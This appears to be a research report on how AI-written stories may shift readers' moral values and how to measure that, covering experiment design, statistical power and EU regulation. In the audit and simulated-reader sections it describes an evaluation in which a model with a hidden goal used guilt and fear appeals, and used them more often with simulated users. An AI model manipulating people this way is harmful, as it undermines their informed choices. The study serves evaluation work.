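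Post-training also made the model's continuations of professional and amateur fiction much more alike. Three other model families showed a similar loss of emotional intensity. But Li and colleagues did not test readers, and the effect on persuasion could go either way. Calmer stories may absorb readers less and so influence them less. But people who read many of these stories may also come to believe that decent people rarely need to fight about anything.

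Developers can partly correct the blandness. Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, trained a small model to predict how suspenseful or funny the next passage should be, and used it to guide a larger one. The rise and fall of suspense and humour in the larger model's stories became 12% to 35% closer to that in human stories, although most of the tests used AI models in place of human readers. More gripping stories could make any remaining moral slant more influential.

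Children's stories are a further concern because parents may ask for "a bedtime story for my daughter" and let the model decide the rest. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) describes earlier research that found gender stereotypes in AI bedtime stories. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) proposes the standard that changing only the child's gender should not systematically narrow the abilities, activities and roles in the stories.

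A model's default tendencies matter less when readers specify what they want. Gupta and colleagues found that people who generate fiction often write long, detailed requests, unlike the one-line prompts in most of this research. The slant researchers measure may therefore affect casual users more than the heavy users who read most of the stories.

### Stories made to order

Some heavy users ask for nearly the same story again and again. One sent more than 30 similar requests about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to 1994 to prevent her parents' forced marriage. Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI could produce a "solipsistic reader-writer", who directs and reads fiction with no other person involved. A human author may surprise such readers or refuse to write what they want, while a chatbot usually complies.

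Readers who enjoy seeing their opponents humiliated could ask an AI for that plot every evening. Each story would probably change their views very little, because they already agree with it. The larger effect may come from what they stop reading, such as novels that make an opponent sympathetic.

If stories that confirm people's views also strengthen them, the average would not show it. Suppose everyone above the median moves up by 0.1 SD and everyone below it moves down by 0.1 SD. The average stays the same, and half the population is still above the old median. But the share more than two SDs above the old average rises from 2.3% to 2.9%, and the share at the opposite extreme rises by the same amount.

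So far this is only a possibility. The conversations show what people asked for but not what they believed before or afterwards, and many of the requests were for romance, vampires and time travel. Repetition is also not new. Gupta and colleagues cite a study of audiobook users in which one person listened to the same crime trilogy repeatedly, for more than five hours a day.

### What a small shift adds up to

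Suppose AI stories with a particular message shift an attitude by 0.05 standard deviations on average, a little under half the average effect of films and broadcasts in field experiments. If attitudes follow a normal curve, the share of people above the old median would rise from 50% to 52%. In a country with 50 million adults, that would be a net increase of about a million people above the old median.

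This result assumes that everyone reads the stories, that the effect lasts and that nobody reads stories with the opposite message. The table relaxes each assumption in turn. Its figures are invented, except for how much the effect fades, which is about as much as the effect of AI political conversations faded over a month.

| Assumption | Average shift (SD) | Share above the old median | Net change among 50 million adults |
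|---|---|---|---|
| All three hold | 0.05 | 52.0% | 1,000,000 |
| Only 20% of people read the stories | 0.01 | 50.4% | 200,000 |
| Only 40% of the effect lasts | 0.02 | 50.8% | 400,000 |
| 30% of readers get the opposite message | 0.02 | 50.8% | 400,000 |
| All three fail | 0.0016 | 50.06% | 32,000 |

The last row comes from multiplying the three reductions:

0.05 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0016

The factor for opposing stories is 0.4 because 70% of readers move one way and 30% move the other. A change of 32,000 people could still decide a very close vote, but no survey of ordinary size would detect it.

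Any estimate of AI stories' influence also depends on what people would have read or watched otherwise. If an AI drama shifts viewers by 0.05 SD but replaces a human one that would have shifted them by 0.04 SD in the same direction, the AI has added only 0.01 SD. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones, 2024) similarly argues that AI persuasion in general may add little if it is no better than the best human messages.

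A small average shift may also reflect a large change in a few people. If 2% of the population reads so many stories that it shifts by 0.5 SD and nobody else reads any, the average shift is 0.01 SD, the same as if 20% shifted by 0.05 SD. The first case may be more realistic because people use AI for fiction unevenly.

### Which influences add up and which cancel out

Repeated stories could have more influence than the table suggests. Imagine that someone reads one slanted story a month, each story adds 0.05 SD, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives each month. The total eventually levels off, just after each new story, at:

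0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.083 SD

That would put about 53% of such readers above the old median. With a story every week and the same rate of fading, the total would be about 0.24 SD and the share about 60%. These figures are probably too high, because they assume that the fiftieth story with the same message is as persuasive as the first. But repetition can also make a claim seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* warns that AI could exploit this effect by boosting repetitive messages across many accounts.

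Influences from rival operators tend to cancel out. If 100 operators each pushed readers by 0.05 SD in a random direction, and people read an equal mix of their stories, the net push would typically be only about 0.005 SD (0.05 ÷ √100). A slant that the leading models share would not cancel out. If 100 story apps all ran models with the same slant of 0.05 SD, readers who switched between apps would still get the full 0.05 SD. Unintended slants could therefore affect a population more than planted messages.

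Such a slant is also hard for an individual reader to notice. *Echoes in AI* (2025) describes how a single AI text can seem original even though many texts generated from the same prompt are repetitive. In the paper's example, GPT-4 wrote 100 continuations of a Kafka short story and kept returning to the same ideas.

Attention limits all these effects. Producers released 17 times as many dramas, but viewers' time didn't grow to match. The extra stories mostly compete with one another, and with books, friends and news that may carry other values.

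People who each read a different story also lack the common knowledge that made the Mexican loudspeaker drama about domestic violence more influential than the private CDs. A personalised story may convince a woman that violence against wives is wrong, but it gives her no reason to think her neighbours have read anything similar. Personalised AI stories should therefore change social norms less than they change private attitudes, unless people share them. Many people in China watch the same AI dramas, so this loss comes from personalisation rather than from AI itself.

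Private stories are also harder to criticise. Reviewers can object to a television drama that makes psychiatric patients look dangerous, because everyone can watch the same episodes. If an app wrote a million versions, critics would need a large sample to show that most of them have the same fault.

### Good causes

The same doubts apply when the message is benign. A health department could commission thousands of AI stories that counter "Murder at the Mall" by showing psychiatric patients using their day passes to visit family or go to work. Stories designed to reduce stigma have had some of the larger effects in experiments, but researchers usually chose what the participants read or watched. People who would choose such a story are probably sympathetic already, and they will still see thrillers about violent patients. If all three assumptions in the table failed, the campaign would change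 the balance of opinion by the same 32,000 people.

Anti-stigma stories might be worth funding even if they shift attitudes only slightly, since they cost so little. But a group that wanted to lock patients up could fund hostile stories for the same reason. Anyone who accepts a small immediate shift as proof that anti-stigma stories work should also accept one as proof that hostile stories do harm.

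Stories for a good cause can also mislead. A set of stories in which no patient is ever violent would leave readers with the false belief that patients never are, though this is less harmful than believing that most are dangerous. AI may also introduce stereotypes. Elkins describes an exploratory study of five AI systems that repeatedly cast Indigenous characters as guardians of the environment, even when told to avoid stereotypes. A campaign using such stories could make readers feel warmer towards Indigenous people while narrowing their idea of who those people are.

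## How to measure the influence of AI stories on values

A health department that commissioned AI stories about day passes for psychiatric patients could test them by randomly assigning what each person reads. The same design would work for any moral issue on which reasonable people disagree.

### Four texts to compare

An AI first writes pairs of stories that share the same doctor, patient, town, length and style. In both stories, the doctor signs a day pass for the patient. In the favourable version, the patient spends the day helping his sister move house, and the doctor is glad to have trusted him. In the unfavourable version, the patient frightens a child in a shop, and the doctor regrets signing the pass.

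Researchers then randomly give each participant either one of these stories, a plain text that makes the same points as the favourable story, or a placebo story on another topic.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Favourable story and unfavourable story | The moral direction, with the topic and the story form held constant |
| Favourable story and plain text | What the story form adds to the content |
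| Either story and placebo story | The total effect of reading that story, including any effect of being reminded of the issue |

Suppose support for day passes averages 50 out of 100 after the placebo, 56 after the favourable stories and 48 after the unfavourable ones. The midpoint between 56 and 48 is 52, which is 2 points above the placebo. If the two morals have equally strong effects in opposite directions, those 2 points come from thinking about day passes at all, and each moral shifts support by 4 points. The experiment with the monkey scene had no story with the opposite moral, so it couldn't separate the effect of a reminder from a change of mind in this way.

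The two endings also give readers different evidence about how patients behave, so the researchers should add some pairs in which the events are identical and only the characters' reactions differ. If only the pairs with different events change moral judgements, readers are probably responding to what they have learned about patients.

### Checking that the stories match

If the unfavourable stories are more gripping than the favourable ones, comparing them can't separate the effect of moral direction from the effect of absorption. Readers' ratings of transportation can show that the stories differ in absorption, but not which features of the text caused the difference.

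*ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) shows how to score such features automatically. Student annotators rated 620 posts and comments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. They scored each one from 1 to 5 on features such as suspense (hints about what will happen) and curiosity (gaps in what has already happened). The team then trained small language models to predict the ratings, and these did better than much larger Llama models without that training.

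The annotators often disagreed about whether a comment contained a story. Some were consistently stricter than others, so the team treated the disagreement as information. A model trained on the spread of opinions classified 88% of new texts correctly, compared with 82% for one trained only on the majority opinion.

The team also scored 963,253 comments posted from 2013 to 2015 on ChangeMyView, where people publicly mark comments that changed their minds. About 1.1% of comments earn this mark. A comment one standard deviation higher on the story score had 1.57 times the odds of earning it, which would raise a 1.1% chance to about 1.7%. Curiosity had the strongest relationship with persuasion. Surprise was associated with slightly less persuasion when the team scored it on the full scale, but with more persuasion when they recorded only whether it was present.

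These are correlations, and people who tell stories well may also argue well in ways the analysis missed. The comments were arguments rather than fiction, and the team dropped world-building as a feature because it was rare in them. World-building is common in novels, so researchers would need people to rate some fiction before relying on these models to match stories.

### What to ask, and when

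After reading, participants answer questions about four things:

- Moral judgement: is it wrong for a hospital to give a day pass to a particular patient, whose history the question describes in full?
- Belief: out of 1,000 patients on day passes, how many will hurt someone?
- Perceived norm: what share of people in your town would approve of day passes?
- Behaviour: how would you divide a £1 bonus between a charity that helps patients live in the community and one that supports victims of crime?

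Describing the patient in full keeps the groups from imagining different people. A further question about prisoners on parole would help show whether readers have changed a general principle. The choice between charities can detect a shift in either direction, whereas a petition in favour of day passes mainly detects shifts towards them.

Half the participants answer immediately after reading the story, and everyone answers six weeks later. If the later answers differ between the two halves, answering the first time affected people's opinions. The later survey should look like an unrelated project, with the questions about day passes mixed with others about parks and taxes. Otherwise people may remember the story and try to be consistent, or guess what the researchers hope to find.

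Measuring a real choice matters because attitudes can predict behaviour poorly. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI model talked to participants about one of eight causes, such as protecting trees. They could then sign a real petition with their name and email address. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Support for the petition rose by only 0.15 SD in the second experiment.

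Instructing the model to give facts about the issue changed attitudes the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a mixture of strategies. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, the correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing was .18. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because a correlation across eight strategies has to reach about .71 to be statistically significant. A more informative result is that attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who did. An experiment that measured only attitudes would have missed much of the effect on supporters.

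The AI also asked people directly to sign, which a story rarely does. Stories would probably have a smaller effect on behaviour than these conversations.

### How many readers

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, an experiment needs roughly this many people in each:

*n* = 16 ÷ *d*²

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance, the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of passing it, and the 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both groups' averages. The table also allows for a quarter of participants not returning for the second survey.

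| Effect to detect (SD) | People per group | With 25% dropout | Total for four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 200 | 270 | 1,100 |
| 0.10 | 1,600 | 2,100 | 8,500 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 8,500 | 34,000 |

Ashkinaze and colleagues aimed for 300 people per group in their experiments with the As-If Machine, enough to detect an effect of about 0.23 SD. For stories that people read at home, 0.1 SD is a more realistic effect size to plan for, since films and broadcasts averaged about that in field experiments.

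Planning a study around a larger effect can produce a result that is hard to interpret. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) expected an effect of 0.33 SD, based on an earlier study of personalised persuasion. They divided 835 people into five groups and found that personalised arguments by GPT-4 persuaded people no more than a neutral text (−0.01 SD). But with about 167 people per group, the margin of error is roughly 0.2 SD either way, so GPT-4 could still have had an effect of 0.1 SD.

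An experiment needs fewer people if it also asks for their opinions several weeks before the story. If these earlier answers correlate at .7 with the later ones, adjusting for them roughly halves the number needed. The long gap makes it less likely that the early questions will reveal the study's purpose.

### Why more readers can't replace more stories

The calculation above treats all stories as equally persuasive, but they probably vary in this just as they do in how absorbing they are.

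If the true effect varies between pairs with a standard deviation of *t*, then with *m* pairs and *n* readers per group, the standard error of the average effect is about:

√(*t*² ÷ *m* + 2 ÷ *n*)

More readers shrink only the second part. The table assumes that *t* is 0.15 SD.

| Story pairs | Readers per group | Standard error (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 16,000 | 0.150 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 0.043 |
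| 100 | 1,900 | 0.036 |

An 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.1 SD requires a standard error of about 0.036. With fewer than 18 pairs, variation between stories alone makes the standard error larger than that, however many readers take part.

In the first petition experiment, participants could click up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation behind their petition. Those whom the AI had tried to persuade clicked 2.3 more times on average, but the difference was no longer statistically significant without the petition about child poverty. The effect on signing was more consistent across petitions. However, the researchers' main statistical model assumed that the AI had the same effect on every petition, although it allowed some petitions to be more popular than others. An analysis of stories should let the effect vary from pair to pair.

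The choice of stories also limits what a study can conclude. If researchers pick the most moving stories a model produces, they learn how much its best stories can influence values. To learn about the influence of the stories people actually read, they should draw requests at random from real use and give them to several models.

### Separating personalisation from participation

The experiments with the As-If Machine couldn't separate the effect of personal fit from that of co-writing, and Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest switching off one part of the system at a time. An experiment can do this by testing all four combinations of personal fit and co-writing, each present or absent, with both favourable and unfavourable stories. In this invented example, each figure is the difference between the effects of the favourable and unfavourable stories, in standard deviations.

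| | Fixed story | Personalised story |
|---|---|---|
| Reader only reads | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Reader makes choices | 0.12 | 0.25 |

Personalisation adds 0.05 SD for people who only read and 0.13 SD for people who make choices, so combining personalisation with participation adds 0.08 SD more than the sum of their separate effects. A researcher who compared only people who read a non-personalised story (0.10 SD) with people who made choices in a personalised one (0.25 SD) could not tell how much of the difference came from personalisation, participation or the combination.

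Personalised stories may also contain more everyday detail than fixed ones, which could make them more persuasive to any reader. Researchers can control for this by giving each personalised story to a second reader with a different job, home and family, so that both groups read the same stories and only the fit differs. To isolate the effect of making choices, they can give each finished story to someone who makes no choices, as in the homelessness experiment. If the story is personalised, the new reader has to resemble the original one closely enough for it to fit.

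This design needs far more participants. Detecting that personalisation adds 0.1 SD on average takes about 12,800 participants, and detecting that the combination adds an extra 0.1 SD takes about 51,200. The experiments on political conversations included 76,977 people, so a study of this size is feasible, but few research groups could afford it.

### Measuring influence outside experiments

An experiment with one story can't show what happens to someone who reads hundreds. For that, researchers could use a long-term panel, questioning the same people about their values every few months and, with their permission, recording which AI stories they request. If users' approval of revenge rises only after they start asking for revenge stories, that is better evidence of the stories' influence than a single survey of heavy users. But a bitter divorce, for example, could change both a person's reading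 and their values, so a panel can't fully establish the cause.

A company that runs a story app could get stronger evidence by withholding a feature from some users at random. For example, it could turn off personalisation for a random half of its users for six months and then survey everyone, including people who had stopped using the app. The effect would be harder to detect because many users would ignore the feature. If 20% of users read personalised stories and the feature shifts those readers' values by 0.1 SD, the average difference between the groups is only 0.02 SD, and the company would need about 40,000 people in each group to detect it.

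An audit examines the values in a model's stories rather than their effects on readers. Auditors could collect 400 stories written in response to realistic requests and record who breaks a moral rule, why, and whether the plot rewards or punishes them. If about half the stories reward the rule-breaker, the margin of error is 5 percentage points. They could then change one detail in the requests, such as the rule-breaker's sex or nationality, and see whether the outcomes change. Developers often replace their models, so auditors would have to repeat the audit for each new version.

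An audit can find a slant but can't show that it influences anyone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a test of Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. Others talked to one with only the hidden goal, and a control group read one-sided information cards.

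In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. But it was about equally successful at changing people's opinions on policy in both cases, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Counting suspicious passages in a model's stories could therefore be a misleading way to measure the stories' influence.

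### Whether simulated readers can replace people

Researchers can instruct an AI model to answer as a retired nurse or a young farmer would, and collect its responses to thousands of stories in an afternoon. If the responses matched those of real people, this would remove most of the cost of a large experiment.

Akbulut and colleagues also found that their model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated users than with people. They think this is because simulated users converse differently. A test that used only simulated users would have overstated how often the model manipulates people. This result concerns the model's behaviour rather than readers' attitudes, but it is a good reason to check simulated readers before trusting them.

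Researchers could check simulated readers by giving them and people the same 100 new pairs of stories. The simulation should predict which pairs change people's judgements most, by how much, and how much of the change remains after six weeks. The stories need to be new, because a model may have learned the results of famous experiments from its training data. Researchers should also repeat the check in each country they want to study. In the DeepMind test, outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

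Adding simulated readers doesn't correct a systematic error. If a simulation overstates the effect of stories by 0.1 SD, using a million simulated readers will produce a precise estimate that is still 0.1 SD too high, an error as large as the effect researchers are looking for. Until such checks succeed, simulated readers are better suited to preparation, such as finding confusing passages or badly matched pairs before people see them.

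### What the rules cover

The European Union's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
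3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban has applied since February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate.

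The ban doesn't mention or exempt fiction. It could cover an AI character that deceives a user into a dangerous act, or an AI drama with images that flash too quickly for viewers to notice. It probably doesn't cover a series that slowly makes readers more tolerant of revenge, because a change in values is not itself a decision and it would be hard to trace a particular harm to the stories. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly.

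Recent changes to the Act do little about stories. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* describes the new bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, as covering fake nude images and child sexual abuse material. From the same date, older systems must also mark the text they generate as artificial in a form that software can read, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), but readers won't see the mark unless an app displays it.

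The EU has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, which the European Commission describes as voluntary. Its safety chapter is relevant only to the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the chapter requires developers always to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines this as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers.

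This definition covers beliefs as well as behaviour and doesn't exclude fiction. A government that used AI stories to spread a false belief across a country would probably fit it. A slant that nobody planned is harder to call "strategic", and stories that readers request to confirm their own views hardly fit the definition. The code also lists large samples and adequate statistical power among the signs of a sound evaluation, but it doesn't require developers to test stories.

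The DeepMind test covered conversations about policy, finance and health. Akbulut and colleagues mention companionship and romance as subjects for future tests, and did not assess the use of AI to write material for influence campaigns. Their list of tactics would also need changes for fiction. Counting appeals to fear would flag most thrillers, which are meant to frighten readers, but miss a gentle story in which obedience is always rewarded.

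### Consent and debriefing

Before they agree to take part, participants should learn that they will read stories about sensitive issues, that an AI may have written them, and that the researchers will explain the full purpose only at the end. Everyone should receive the same notice about AI, because believing that an AI wrote a story can make it less absorbing. In the As-If experiments, participants learned the general scenario in advance, and those in the science-funding experiment also received a warning about medical content. Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that others could use their system without that disclosure.

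If the second survey is disguised, explaining the study's purpose straight after the story would spoil the later results, but waiting means people may spend six weeks holding an opinion the experiment gave them. Researchers can reduce the harm by keeping false claims out of the stories and choosing issues with two defensible sides. The consent form can also ask people to agree to several surveys without revealing which ones are connected.

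Measuring real behaviour has its own drawbacks. In the petition experiments, signatures went to real campaigns, and explaining the study afterwards does not withdraw them. The DeepMind team avoided this by inventing the organisations that participants could donate to, but this involved more deception. To correct it, the team had participants watch a video, read an explanation and answer questions to show they had understood. A small donation to one of two real charities requires no deception and does not commit participants to a public position.

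Companies that experiment on their users need consent too, even if the terms of service allow the research. Withholding a personalisation feature from some users for six months does them little harm, but secretly adding a moral slant to their stories would be much harder to justify, especially if some of them are children.

Debriefing may not reverse a story's influence. In the experiments with slanted writing assistants, a warning right after the task did not reduce the shift in people's views. Researchers should therefore question a random sample of participants again a week after the debriefing. If the groups still differ, the researchers can offer everyone the story with the opposite moral and check whether that reduces the difference.
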